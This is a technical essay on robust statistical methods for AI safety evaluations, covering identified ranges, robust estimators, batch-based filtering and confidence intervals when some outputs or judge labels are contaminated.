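The software that scores outputs can make mistakes, even in a controlled experiment where nobody tampers with the outputs. A wrong label has the same effect on the count as a replaced output. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each, and used an automatic judge to label the harmful replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% of requests received at least one harmful reply, compared with 1.6% when the model gave a single reply at temperature 0. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, independently of each other, a request that never received a harmful reply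 would still have a 63% chance of being counted. The judge was probably more accurate than that on at least some models, because the share for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, which false alarms alone would produce at a rate of about 1 in 50,000. Still, an error rate that would be negligible in most evaluations can determine the result here.

### What it costs to narrow the range

One objection to worst-case ranges is that they are too wide to use. In the running example, a range of 0 to 8% is consistent with both a model that never breaks the rule and one that breaks it in about one response in twelve. The worst case also seems a poor guide when an evaluator has good reason to think that no adversary has tampered with the data.

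*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a procedure that answers much of this objection. The analyst starts with the range that follows from the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows it. Readers can then see how much of a conclusion rests on the data and how much on assumptions they may not share. The table does this for the running example, where each of the last three rows adds one assumption to the 5% limit.

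| Assumption | Mixture | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on ε | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| ε is at most 5% | 0 to 3.2% | 0 to 8% |
| 20 of the 30 violations are certainly clean | 2.0% to 3.2% | 2% to 8% |
| Contaminated outputs never break the rule | 3% to 3.2% | 3% to 8% |
| The evaluator knows which 50 outputs are contaminated, and 2 of them are violations | 2.9% | 2.8% to 7.8% |

Checking the violations raises the lower end of the range but not the upper end, which is what matters for a claim of safety. To lower the upper end substantially, the evaluator needs either a smaller ε or evidence that the contamination was unrelated to the content of the outputs. Assuming they were unrelated lowers the upper end from 8% to 3.2%, so that assumption deserves the most scrutiny. A log showing that a tool crashed equally often on easy and hard tasks would support it, but couldn't rule out every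 other link between crashes and content.

Knowing which outputs are contaminated helps more when the evaluator compares two models. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives a formula for the range of the difference between two medical treatments when some yes-or-no results are flagged as unusable. If we apply it to two AI models with 5% of outputs flagged in each sample, the range for the difference between their rates is 10 percentage points wide. Without the flags, the range would be 20 points wide under replacement, provided neither rate is close to 0 or 100%.

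Horowitz and Manski reject reporting an observed figure, such as the 3% here, without stating ε, because without a limit on the share of errors nobody can say how far the figure might be from the truth. Robust estimators limit how much bad data can shift an estimate, but they can't show where in the identified range the truth lies. An evaluator unwilling to commit to one value of ε can instead calculate how large ε can be before a given claim fails. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski with the first formal definition of such a limit.

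Some plausible assumptions do not narrow the range of rates that the data allow. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how to estimate the true rate of a property, such as toxicity, when language models supply the labels. If nothing is known about the labellers' accuracy, the data allow any rate from 0 to 100%. In that case, any method that produces valid 95% confidence intervals must return that whole range at least 90% of the time, whatever the sample size. Assuming that a labeller flags toxic replies at least as often as harmless ones doesn't narrow the range, because a labeller that flags both equally often satisfies the assumption but provides no information.

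A measured limit on each kind of error does help. Suppose a judge flags a share w of the responses, and a check against human labels shows that it catches at least a share s of real violations and clears at least a share c of harmless responses. The true rate then lies between (w + c − 1)/c and w/s. With w = 3%, s = 90% and c = 99%, the range is 2.0% to 3.3%. If both s and c are 95%, the range is 0 to 3.2%, the same as the mixture range for ε = 5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing that the judge rarely flags harmless responses.

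Keeping the results of several judges separate can also help. In a toxicity example with three language models, Chen and colleagues found that using each model's own accuracy roughly halved the width of the range, compared with counting only how many of the three flagged a text. Separate results can also reveal that an assumption is false. If a second judge with the same claimed accuracy flags 6% of the same responses, its results imply a true rate of at least 5.1%, while the first judge's imply at most 3.3%, so at least one of the accuracy figures is wrong for these responses.

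## Estimators that limit the effect of bad samples

The choice of estimator doesn't affect an identified range, which describes what we could learn from unlimited data. It matters with a finite sample because a few bad outputs can move some averages much further than others. *Robust estimators* limit that movement. They work well for quantities such as cost or running time, where a single bad value can be enormous. For yes-or-no outcomes, they often do worse than simple counting unless the outputs come in groups.

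### Planted values in a small sample

Suppose an agent completes ten tasks in 7, 4, 9, 6, 8, 10, 5, 8, 6 and 7 minutes, an average of 7. If a faulty log records the last time as 1,000 minutes, the average becomes 106.3, and larger errors can raise it without limit. The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest share of contaminated samples that can push its estimate to an arbitrarily wrong or uninformative value. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

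Three other estimators hold out longer:

- The *median* is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values.
- The *trimmed mean* deletes a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. With a share of 20%, it deletes the two shortest and the two longest times here.
- The *median of means* splits the values at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. To keep the example simple, the blocks here are the five successive pairs.

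The table shows what happens when 1,000 replaces the second time in the last pair, then in the last two pairs, and so on.

| Planted values | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median of means | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 106.3 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 205.5 | 7.7 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 304.5 | 172.7 | 502.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 503.5 | 504 | 503.5 | 504.5 |

The trimmed mean fails at three planted values because it deletes only two from the top. The median of means fails when bad values reach three of the five blocks. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) gives the general condition that the number of blocks must be more than twice the number of bad values. This estimator is the ordinary mean when there is only one block, and the median when each block contains one value. The median fails only when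 half the values are bad. No estimator can do better in general, because when half the values are bad, the sample alone may not show which half is clean.

Bad samples can still shift an estimate when their share is below the estimator's breakdown point. Two planted values move the median of means from 6.5 to 9 minutes, which may be too large a shift for the intended use.

### The cost on clean data

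If no output is bad, robust estimators are usually less precise than the mean. For large samples from a normal distribution, the standard error of the 20% trimmed mean is about 7% larger than that of the mean. The median's standard error is about 25% larger, so the median needs about 57% more data to be as precise as the mean.

When data are lopsided, these estimators can also have a bias that more data can't remove. In the earlier cost example, 950 tasks cost $1 each and 50 cost $21, for an average of $2. If all 1,000 results are clean, $2 is the right answer, but the median and the 5% trimmed mean both give $1. The median of means can get closer, but only by protecting against fewer bad values. With ten blocks of 100 tasks, a typical block contains five expensive tasks and the estimate is about $2, but it can withstand only four bad values. Withstanding 50 takes at least 101 blocks, which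 leaves nine tasks in each. Most of those blocks contain no expensive task, so the estimate is $1 again.

An error of this size is unavoidable if the evaluator knows nothing about the clean distribution except that its standard deviation σ is finite. In that case the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee with probability 1 − δ is, up to a constant factor,

σ × ( √(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε )

De Juan and Mazuelas prove that the median of means achieves this rate. Only the first term shrinks as the sample grows. Ignoring constants, with ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the second term exceeds the first once there are more than about 74 outputs. In the cost example, σ is $4.36, so σ√ε is $0.97, close to the median's error of $1.

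An evaluator who knows more about the shape of the clean distribution can get a smaller error. The next table gives the error that remains with unlimited data, in standard deviations, for ε = 5% and without constant factors.

| Clean distribution | Best possible | Median of means | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Light tails (extreme values about as rare as in a bell curve) | ε√log(1/ε) = 0.09 | ε^(2/3) = 0.14 | 0.09 |
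| Bell curve | ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The error of the median of means depends on how the block averages are spread around their own median, which equals the true mean when the distribution is symmetric. The error of the trimmed mean depends on the tails, where it deletes values, so lighter tails reduce it. Costs and running times are often lopsided with long tails, so neither property helps much with them. The constants in these theorems are also large, and de Juan and Mazuelas did not try to make them small, so the rates can guide the choice of estimator but should not be used to compute error bars.

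### Why trimming fails for yes-or-no outcomes

In the running example, scoring each violation as 1 and every other response as 0 gives 30 ones and 970 zeros. Trimming the top 5% deletes 50 responses, including all 30 violations, so the estimated rate is zero. The median is also zero. The median of means needs at least 101 blocks to handle 50 bad outputs, and about three quarters of those blocks contain no violation, so it gives zero as well.

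All three estimators would give the same answer if every response were clean. Trimming the top 5% gives an estimate of zero whenever violations make up 5% of the sample or less, and the median is zero whenever they make up less than half. Trimming relies on bad values being more extreme than clean ones, but here planted and genuine violations both score 1, which is the most extreme value in the clean data.

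Trimming is useful for finding the lower end of the identified range under mixture contamination, which is the value left after deleting the top 5% of samples. Reporting that lower end as the estimate is a mistake.

The usual argument against the mean is much weaker for a rate. In a sample of 1,000, each bad output can change the rate by at most 1/n, or 0.1 points, so 50 bad outputs can change it by at most 5 points. That can still make the result uninformative, since replacing the 30 violations, 3% of the sample, brings the observed rate to zero. But no other estimator is more robust here. *Robust fitting of the binomial model* (Ruckstuhl and Welsh, 2001) found that for single yes-or-no outcomes the maximum likelihood estimator, which is the observed share, cannot be improved on.

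### What plain frequencies guarantee

Bateni and Dalalyan prove a similar result for outputs that fall into any number of categories. If the evaluator simply reports the share of the sample in each category, the expected total variation error is at most

√(s/n) + 2ε

where s is the number of categories with non-zero probability. The bound holds even under replacement contamination.

The bound's two terms come from separate steps. Replacing one output moves 1/n of the total from one category to another, so εn replacements move at most ε. In the clean sample, the average error for a category with probability θ is at most its standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and half the sum of these errors over s categories is at most ½√(s/n). Adding the two terms gives ½√(s/n) + ε, which is half the published bound. For the running example, with three categories and ε = 5%, the published bound is 15.5 points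 and the tighter bound is 7.7.

Categories that the model never uses don't count towards s. If an evaluator sorts replies into 200 categories and the model's replies only ever fall into 12 of them, s is 12, and the evaluator doesn't need to know this beforehand.

Contamination matters more as the sample grows, because the number of bad outputs that sampling noise can mask grows only in proportion to √(sn), where s is the number of categories and n is the sample size. With three categories, noise can mask about 55 bad outputs in a sample of 1,000 (5.5%) and about 550 in a sample of 100,000 (0.55%).

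No estimator improves on this rate, because models with different violation rates can produce the same data. With 5% mixture contamination, a model that never breaks the rule and one that breaks it 5.26% of the time can both have an observed violation rate of 5%, so any estimate is at least 2.6 percentage points off for one of them. Bateni and Dalalyan combine this argument with the ordinary limit on sampling precision to show that every estimator has a worst-case error of at least c(√(s/n) + ε), for some constant c > 0.

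The theorem allows improvement by a constant factor. In the comparison above, an evaluator who knows that ε is 5% could report 2.6%, the middle of the range, and be wrong by at most 2.6 points, whereas the plain frequency is wrong by 5 points if the model is harmless. Reporting the middle reduces the largest possible error but doesn't narrow the range.

Total variation distance is the same for a rise from 0 to 5% as for one from 50% to 55%, which is a drawback for rare behaviour. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, is 0.16 for the first rise and only 0.035 for the second. Plain frequencies achieve the best possible rate under this distance too, but the contamination term is √ε instead of ε. The contamination term exceeds sampling noise when there are more than roughly s bad outputs, regardless of sample size. In the running example, that threshold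 is about three bad outputs.

These are worst cases. When Bateni and Dalalyan mixed Zola's sentence lengths into a sample from Dumas, the Hellinger error grew roughly in proportion to ε. It grew with the square root of ε when they made the two distributions as different as possible.

### Filtering high-dimensional data

Some evaluations average many numbers per response. A text embedding, for example, represents a response by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the average embedding summarises what a set of responses is about. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) explains why bad points are hard to spot in such data. If the data follow a standard bell curve in each of d dimensions, nearly every clean point lies about √d from the mean. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points can place them all together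 at that distance, so that none looks unusual by itself, and still shift the mean by about ε√d. For d = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the shift is 1.6 standard deviations. However, the cluster also raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 48. A *filtering* algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is suspiciously high, it deletes the points furthest out in that direction and repeats the process. In theory this reduces the error to the order of ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions, but it needs on the order of d/ε² samples, or 400,000 here. Anderson and Phillips adjusted the threshold for suspicious variance to suit smaller samples. On simulated bell-curve data, the best filters then had roughly the same error as an average of the clean points alone. They also report significant improvements over the plain average on embeddings from language models,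 although such data need not follow a bell curve.

### Outputs that come in groups

Filtering works because bad points that shift the mean also increase the spread. The spread of single yes-or-no outcomes doesn't help identify contamination, because their variance is always r(1 − r) for an observed rate r. It becomes useful again if the outputs come in groups that are each either entirely clean or entirely suspect, such as all the outputs from one server or one contractor. Ruckstuhl and Welsh found that when each observation is a count out of several trials, an estimator can be more robust than the observed share.

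Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, illustrate the advantage of keeping samples grouped by source with three groups, one of them bad. The evaluator averages the two groups with the closest rates. If three contractors report violation rates of 2.8%, 3.3% and 9%, the estimate is 3.05%. If the bad group is one of the two averaged, its rate is close to that of a clean group, so it shifts the estimate only a little. Pooling all the outputs would let the bad contractor shift the estimate by up to 33 percentage points.

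Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced the general problem. Their example was a company that learns how people mistype words from millions of phones, a few of which belong to saboteurs. In their model, a share ε of the groups is bad. Each clean group contains k independent outputs from a distribution within a distance η of the target. The adversary may read the clean groups before writing the bad ones, but can't remove any clean group. Given enough groups, Qiao and Valiant estimate the target distribution with an error of the order of

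η + ε/√k

The factor √k appears because small differences between models are easier to detect in groups of outputs than in single outputs. Suppose one model breaks the rule 3% of the time and another 4%. For single outputs, the two distributions differ by 1 percentage point, which an adversary who controls 5% of the data can hide. In groups of 100, three or fewer violations occur in 65% of groups at the lower rate and 43% at the higher one. An adversary who changes 5% of the groups can't hide that 22-point gap. In general, comparing groups of k outputs magnifies a small difference between two rates by about √k, so the adversary can hide only differences of the order of ε/√k.

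### How a bad group gives itself away

For example, an evaluator might collect 200 groups of 100 responses from a model with a true violation rate of 3%, with ten of the groups (5%) being bad. The clean groups contain three violations on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If every response in the bad groups is a violation, the pooled rate rises to 7.85%, but the evaluator can easily identify those ten groups and delete them.

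To avoid detection, an adversary has to keep the bad groups within the normal variation among clean groups. If each bad group had eight violations, no single one would stand out, because about two of the 190 clean groups will contain eight or more by chance. But these bad groups would raise the pooled rate only to 3.25%, and bad groups with no violations would lower it to 2.85%.

A simple estimator for such data is the median of the 200 group rates, which is 3% in all of these cases. This is the median of means with the existing groups as blocks. Random blocks would not help here, because they would spread the 1,000 bad responses across nearly every block. However, with 100 responses per group, the group median moves in steps of one percentage point, so it would also be 3% if the true rate were 3.4%.

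Jain and Orlitsky avoid this by deleting suspicious groups and pooling the rest. Their algorithm compares the observed variance between group rates with r(1 − r)/k, the variance expected if every group came from the same distribution with the pooled rate r. When the bad groups consist entirely of violations, the observed standard deviation is 21 points and the expected one is 2.7. When the bad groups have eight violations each, the observed standard deviation is 2.0 points and the expected one is 1.8. That difference is hard to detect with 200 groups, but these bad groups cause an error of only a quarter of a point.

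If the observed variance is too high, the algorithm gives each group a corruption score. The score is zero for groups near the median rate and the squared distance from the median for the others. The algorithm then deletes groups at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until the total score falls below a limit. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a bad group. With more than two categories, the algorithm must also check combinations such as "refusal or violation". Qiao and Valiant's method examines every combination, which means about a million for 20 categories. Jain and Orlitsky instead use a faster search that is guaranteed to find a combination with at least 56% of the largest discrepancy.

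### Five per cent of groups are bad

The advantage of groups looks very different for the rate, the lower limit and the proven guarantee. The table gives total variation errors, excluding sampling error, when 5% of groups are bad, each group has 100 outputs, and clean groups match the target exactly (η = 0).

| Quantity | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain frequencies, worst case | 5 |
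| ε/√k, without its constant factor | 0.5 |
| Lower limit for any method | 0.18 |
| Guarantee proved by Jain and Orlitsky | 43 |

Qiao and Valiant derive the lower limit by constructing two models with rates of 49.82% and 50.18%. They choose the bad groups so that the overall distribution of group results is identical for both models. No estimator can distinguish the two, even with unlimited groups, so any estimate is off by at least 0.18 percentage points for one of them. In general, the limit is η + ε/(2√(2k)).

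The guarantee is weak because its constant is large. The bound on total variation distance is 50ε√(log(1/ε)/k), which for ε = 5% is smaller than ε only if groups contain more than about 7,500 outputs. At the same ε, the scoring rule behind the guarantee gives a group of 100 outputs a corruption score above zero only if the group's rate is more than 72 percentage points from the median. Qiao and Valiant's theorem is also impractical for small groups. It requires a bad share below 1 in 900, and for a yes-or-no outcome its guarantee is better than that of plain frequencies only if groups contain more than 3,600 outputs.

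In simulations, the algorithm did far better than its guarantee. Jain and Orlitsky compared it with the pooled frequencies and with an "oracle" that was given the list of bad groups and left them out. The groups contained 1,000 outputs in 200 categories, and up to 49% of the groups were bad. The algorithm's error stayed close to the oracle's and far below that of the pooled frequencies. The researchers varied the distance between the bad groups' distribution and the true one and reported the worst result, so the simulated adversary was reasonably strong. Bad groups increased the error most at a moderate distance, where they were hard to detect but different enough to affect the estimate.

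Those results came from very large amounts of synthetic data. The runs with up to 49% bad groups used 80,000 clean groups, or 80 million clean outputs. Jain and Orlitsky set the algorithm's parameters with the help of a small simulation instead of using the values from the proof. An evaluator with 200 groups of 100 outputs could do the same by adding bad groups to simulated data of that size and measuring the remaining error.

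The method also applies to continuous measurements such as response times. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) proves an error bound of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k) for the probability that a value falls in any given interval, or in any union of a fixed number of intervals. The bound holds when up to 40% of the groups are bad. Once half the groups are bad, no method can tell from the data alone which half is clean.

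### When clean groups differ from each other

All these results assume that the clean groups come from nearly the same distribution. The distance η measures how far they depart from this assumption, and using larger or more groups doesn't reduce it. If the rate is 3% overall but ranges from 2% to 4% across clean groups, η is 1 point. The lower limit for groups of 100 then rises from 0.18 to 1.18 points, with the differences between clean groups contributing far more than the bad groups.

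The assumption fails badly if each group consists of repeated responses to a single prompt. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with ten responses each, all 30 violations came from three prompts. The true rate over these prompts is 3%, but the three groups with violations look exactly like bad groups. Deleting them gives an estimate of zero, just as trimming the 30 violations would. The problem is milder when the prompts differ less sharply.

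It is much safer to draw the prompts for every group at random from ordinary use, with one response per prompt. Each response, together with its prompt, is then an independent draw from the target distribution, so η is exactly zero for clean groups. An evaluator can arrange this by shuffling the prompts before dividing them among servers, contractors or days. The mix of easy and difficult prompts then differs between groups only by chance. If one contractor received all the medical questions and another all the coding questions, their results would differ even if both were honest.

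Shuffling doesn't help with faults that affect single outputs. If a search tool fails at random in 5% of runs, a group of 100 runs has only a 0.6% chance of containing no failures, so the group methods have almost no clean groups to work with. Plain frequencies are still within 5 percentage points of the truth, apart from sampling error.

When some benchmark tasks are broken, grouping the runs by task confines each broken task to its own group, but its low score may look the same as that of a difficult task. Shuffling the tasks across groups makes the groups comparable, but it also spreads the broken tasks evenly, so every group has the same bias and comparing the groups won't reveal it. An evaluator has to inspect the tasks to find the broken ones, because neither grouping distinguishes them from difficult ones.

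## Error bars when the contaminated share is known or unknown

With a clean sample, a 95% interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated evaluations. Contamination lowers this share, called the interval's *coverage*, and collecting more outputs lowers it further. An evaluator can correct for this with an upper limit on the contaminated share, ε. Without a useful limit, the theorems support only much weaker conclusions, with a few exceptions, one of which matters for safety testing.

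### How coverage fails

Suppose a model breaks the rule in 3% of ordinary replies, and 1% of the outputs in the sample are planted violations. The expected violation rate in the sample is 0.99 × 3% + 1% = 3.97%. The table gives the probability that the 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate of 3%.

| Responses | Standard error | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.95 points | 0.97 points | 90% |
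| 1,000 | 0.62 points | 0.97 points | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 points | 0.97 points | below 0.1% |

The interval narrows around the wrong value, as it did when the evaluation conditions changed the model's behaviour.

The bootstrap has the same problem. It resamples the collected outputs, and about 1% of each resample is planted, so the recomputed rates scatter around 3.97% and the interval is about the same as Wilson's. The usual proof that the bootstrap works also doesn't apply, because it requires the estimator's distribution to settle into a fixed shape as the sample grows. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) points out that no such shape exists when the contaminated part can be anything.

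Switching to a robust estimator doesn't restore coverage either. Suppose measurements follow a bell curve, except that 5% are contaminated and extremely high. The median rises by only 0.066 standard deviations, but that is 1.6 standard errors with 1,000 measurements and 5 with 10,000. As the sample grows, an ordinary interval around the median therefore also ends up missing the true value almost every time.

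### Adding sampling error to the identified range

If the evaluator has an upper limit on ε, a valid interval has to allow for both sampling error and contamination. How to combine the two depends on the contamination model.

Under mixture contamination, the outputs are independent draws from a distribution with some overall violation rate r, and Wilson's interval is a valid interval for r. In the running example it runs from 2.1% to 4.25%. The evaluator then applies the formulas for the identified range to its two ends. With ε at most 5%:

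- lower end = (2.1% − 5%)/0.95, which is negative and becomes 0
- upper end = 4.25%/0.95 = 4.5%

The result covers the clean rate at least as often as Wilson's interval covers r.

This shortcut fails under replacement contamination because the outputs are no longer independent draws. The evaluator can instead reason about the clean sample, which contained between 0 and 80 violations, since up to 50 of the 1,000 outputs may be replacements. Wilson's interval for the true clean count has the usual coverage, so an interval that spans the Wilson intervals for every count from 0 to 80 has at least that coverage. This wider interval runs from 0 to 9.8%. Adding 5 points to Wilson's upper end of 4.25% gives 9.25%, which is slightly too low because sampling error is larger at a rate of 8% or 9% than at 3%.

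If violations stay at 3% of the sample as it grows, the intervals change as follows:

| Responses | Ordinary Wilson interval | Mixture, ε ≤ 5% | Replacement, ε ≤ 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.25% | 0 to 4.5% | 0 to 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% to 3.35% | 0 to 3.5% | 0 to 8.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% to 3.1% | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 8.2% |
| Unlimited | 3% | 0 to 3.2% | 0 to 8% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 responses removes most of the sampling error from the last two columns. After that, the budget is better spent on lowering the limit on ε, for example by reviewing transcripts by hand. With a limit of 1% and the original 1,000 responses, the mixture interval runs from 1.1% to 4.3% and the replacement interval from 1.3% to 5.4%. The lower end is higher under replacement because that model allows at most ten contaminated responses, whereas the mixture model limits each response's probability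 of contamination to 1%, so more than ten can occur by chance.

For the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a 95% interval around the sample median:

median ± √(2.1π) × (1.36/√n + ε)

Its constants hold when n is large and ε is small. With 1,000 measurements and ε = 5%, the interval extends 0.24 standard deviations to either side, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary interval around the mean. With unlimited data, the wider interval still extends 0.13 standard deviations to either side.

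### When the share is unknown

Often nobody can say whether ε is 0 or 10%. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, use a simple example to show what this costs. An evaluator finds violations in 10% of a very large sample. One explanation is that all outputs are clean and the model breaks the rule 10% of the time. Another is that the model never breaks the rule and 10% of the outputs are planted violations. Both produce exactly the same distribution of data:

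10% violations = 0.9 × (no violations) + 0.1 × (only violations)

An interval that is valid in both cases must contain 0 and 10%, so it is at least 10 percentage points long however many outputs the evaluator collects. This is true even if every output is clean, because the evaluator can't know that. The example also shows why ε can't be estimated from the same data.

Not knowing ε affects the point estimate less than the error bars. Cho and colleagues prove that an estimator that doesn't use ε can have an error of the same order as one that does. For single yes-or-no outcomes, the plain frequency is such an estimator. An evaluator who doesn't know ε can therefore report a good estimate without being able to say how accurate it is.

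"Unknown" usually means that the evaluator has only a cautious ceiling on the contaminated share, such as 5% or 49%. The intervals in the table above remain valid, but they are as wide for a clean sample as for one at the ceiling. Statisticians call an interval *adaptive* if it is valid up to the ceiling and gets shorter when the data are cleaner. For single yes-or-no outcomes at a rate near 50%, no adaptive interval exists. The identified range of 47.4% to 52.6% found earlier for a 5% ceiling applies even if the sample contains no contamination.

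### The cost for a normal mean

Measurements on a continuous scale contain more information, because contamination has to imitate the shape of a whole curve. Luo and Gao worked out how much this helps for the mean of a bell curve whose standard deviation is known, under mixture contamination with a ceiling of 5%. Up to constant factors, the shortest possible lengths are:

- with ε known: 1/√n + ε
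- with ε unknown: 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

If the data are clean, only the first term of each formula is nonzero. Going from 1,000 measurements to a million cuts 1/√n from 0.032 to 0.001, but cuts 1/√(log n) only from 0.38 to 0.27. Halving an error bar that shrinks as 1/√n takes four times as much data, while halving one that shrinks as 1/√(log n) means raising the sample size to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 measurements to a trillion.

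The logarithm comes from the tails of the bell curve. Suppose clean measurements follow a bell curve centred at 0. They could also have come from a bell curve centred slightly to the right, at r, with 5% contamination making up the difference. Contamination can add measurements where the shifted curve, scaled down to 95%, lies below the original, but it can't remove them where the scaled curve lies above the original. The second explanation therefore fails there, which is only far out in the right tail. A sample of n measurements reaches only about √(2 log n) standard deviations into that tail. If r is of order 1/√(log n) or less, the sample contains almost no measurements from the region where the two explanations differ.

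How much longer the interval must be when ε is unknown therefore depends on the clean distribution. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. If its curve is shifted by a small enough amount and scaled down, it never rises above the original. Clean data from the original then match contaminated data from the shifted version exactly, and even unlimited clean data can't separate the two explanations. If the contaminated share can be at most 5%, this happens for shifts of up to about 0.05 on the distribution's own scale. Student's t distributions, whose tails are heavier still, don't allow intervals that shrink to zero either. A uniform distribution has sharp edges that reveal its position, so the interval length is of order 1/n + ε even when ε is unknown. When ε is known, most of these differences disappear, and the length is of order 1/√n + ε for nearly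 all the distributions that Luo and Gao consider. Running times and costs tend to have heavy tails, so an evaluator can expect little from adaptive intervals for them.

Adaptive intervals can be too long to be useful in practice, even for a perfect bell curve. Luo and Gao construct one from the upper and lower tails of the sample and prove that its length is of the best possible order. On clean data it would be about 1.6 standard deviations long with 1,000 measurements and about 0.9 with a million. Inserting the 5% ceiling into the median formula gives intervals of 0.48 and 0.26 standard deviations, respectively. The adaptive interval becomes the shorter of the two only at sample sizes that nobody could collect.

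Other results in the paper also favour the simpler method. If the ceiling is no larger than about 1/√n, which is 3% for 1,000 measurements, not knowing ε lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor. No adaptive interval shrinks to zero if the standard deviation is unknown, even if it is known to within a factor of two, or if contamination can remove clean measurements as well as add bad ones. Bell curves whose centres are up to 0.125 standard deviations apart are within a total variation distance of 5%, so every valid interval has to extend about that far in both directions, which makes it at least 0.25 long. With a million measurements, the median interval is already down to 0.26.

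### What grouped outputs recover

Grouping yes-or-no outcomes can help distinguish violations by the model from contaminated samples, even when single outputs cannot. Suppose the evaluator collects outputs in groups of ten. If the model breaks the rule 10% of the time, about 35% of groups will contain no violation, 39% will contain one and 19% will contain two. If the model never breaks the rule but 10% of the groups are contaminated, at least 90% of groups will contain no violation.

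The next table shows how much this narrows the identified range. It assumes a clean sample with a violation rate of 3%, an unlimited number of groups, and mixture contamination that affects at most 5% of groups.

| Outputs per group | Rates compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3.16% |
| 10 | 2.50% to 3.02% |
| 100 | 2.95% to 3.002% |

These ranges are so narrow partly because they use events that no real sample contains. The upper end for groups of ten depends on how often all ten outputs break the rule, which at a rate of 3% happens less than once in a thousand trillion groups. With a finite number of groups the evaluator sees only the commoner counts, and the logarithm returns. For G groups of k outputs and a true rate p, Cho and colleagues prove that the shortest adaptive interval has a length of order

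√(p(1 − p)/k) × ( 1/√(log G) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) ) + 1/k

with this whole expression capped at p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A further term of (1/k)(1/G + ε) is usually negligible. For 200 groups of 100, p = 3% and an actual share of 5%, the formula gives 2.8 points. The corresponding formula for known ε gives 0.26 points. Both leave out constant factors, so the comparison between them says more than either number alone.

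Cho and colleagues build their interval by *inverting tests*, as Wilson did for clean data. The procedure takes each candidate rate in turn, tests whether the data could have come from it with contamination up to the ceiling, and keeps the candidates that pass. Suppose that 10 of 200 groups of 100 contain no violation, about what a model with a rate of 3% would produce. To test a candidate rate of 2%:

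1. A clean group has no violation with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3%.
2. At least 95% of groups are clean on average, so at least 12.6% of all groups should have none. That is 25 groups.
3. Ten or fewer would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 samples, so the evaluator rejects 2% as too low.

The same test rejects every rate below about 2.3%. If the 20,000 outputs were pooled, with the same ceiling, the lower end of the error bar would be 0. Even if an adversary chose which ten groups to replace, the test would still reject every rate below about 1.9%, so the gain doesn't depend on the bad groups being random.

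A similar test rejects a rate as too high if too few groups have many violations. The full procedure runs such tests with several cut-offs for "few" and "many", each suited to a different level of contamination, and keeps only the rates that pass them all. Extreme cut-offs separate nearby rates better but work only if the data are fairly clean, so the interval is shorter for cleaner data even though no one specifies ε. Luo and Gao had already used this method for bell curves. For grouped counts, it can leave gaps in the interval, because a test may reject one rate as too low while accepting an even lower one. Cho and colleagues close the gaps by rejecting a rate as too low only if the tests also reject every rate below it. Their general algorithm uses more cautious constants than the example above, so its intervals are wider.

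Like the estimators for grouped data, these tests assume that the evaluator has shuffled the prompts between groups.

### No violations in 1,000 responses

There is one case in which an unknown ε does little harm, even for single outputs. Suppose the evaluator samples 1,000 responses and none breaks the rule. Under mixture contamination, each response is clean with probability 1 − ε and a clean response is a violation with probability p. Whatever the contaminated outputs look like, the probability of seeing no violations is at most

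(1 − (1 − ε)p)¹⁰⁰⁰

With clean data, this probability falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.3%, so 0.3% is the usual upper limit. Contamination can only dilute this evidence, because in a mixture, samples are replaced regardless of whether they are violations.

Cho and colleagues show that the interval from 0 to 4 log(2/α)/n is valid for every contaminated share ε below one half, where α is the permitted error rate. For 1,000 responses and α = 5%, the upper limit is 1.5%. This is five times the limit for clean data, but the evaluator needs to know only that most of the sample is clean. Much of the increase comes from the paper's constant, which is larger than necessary. Setting ε to one half in the expression above gives an upper limit of 0.6%. If ε is known to be at most 5%, the limit is 0.31%.

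When the count is low but not zero, the upper end of the interval is also low, at roughly a fixed multiple of the observed rate plus 1/n. Rates near 0 or 100% are much easier to estimate precisely than rates in the middle, so Cho and colleagues measure the best possible interval length separately for each true rate. A single worst-case figure would hide this difference.

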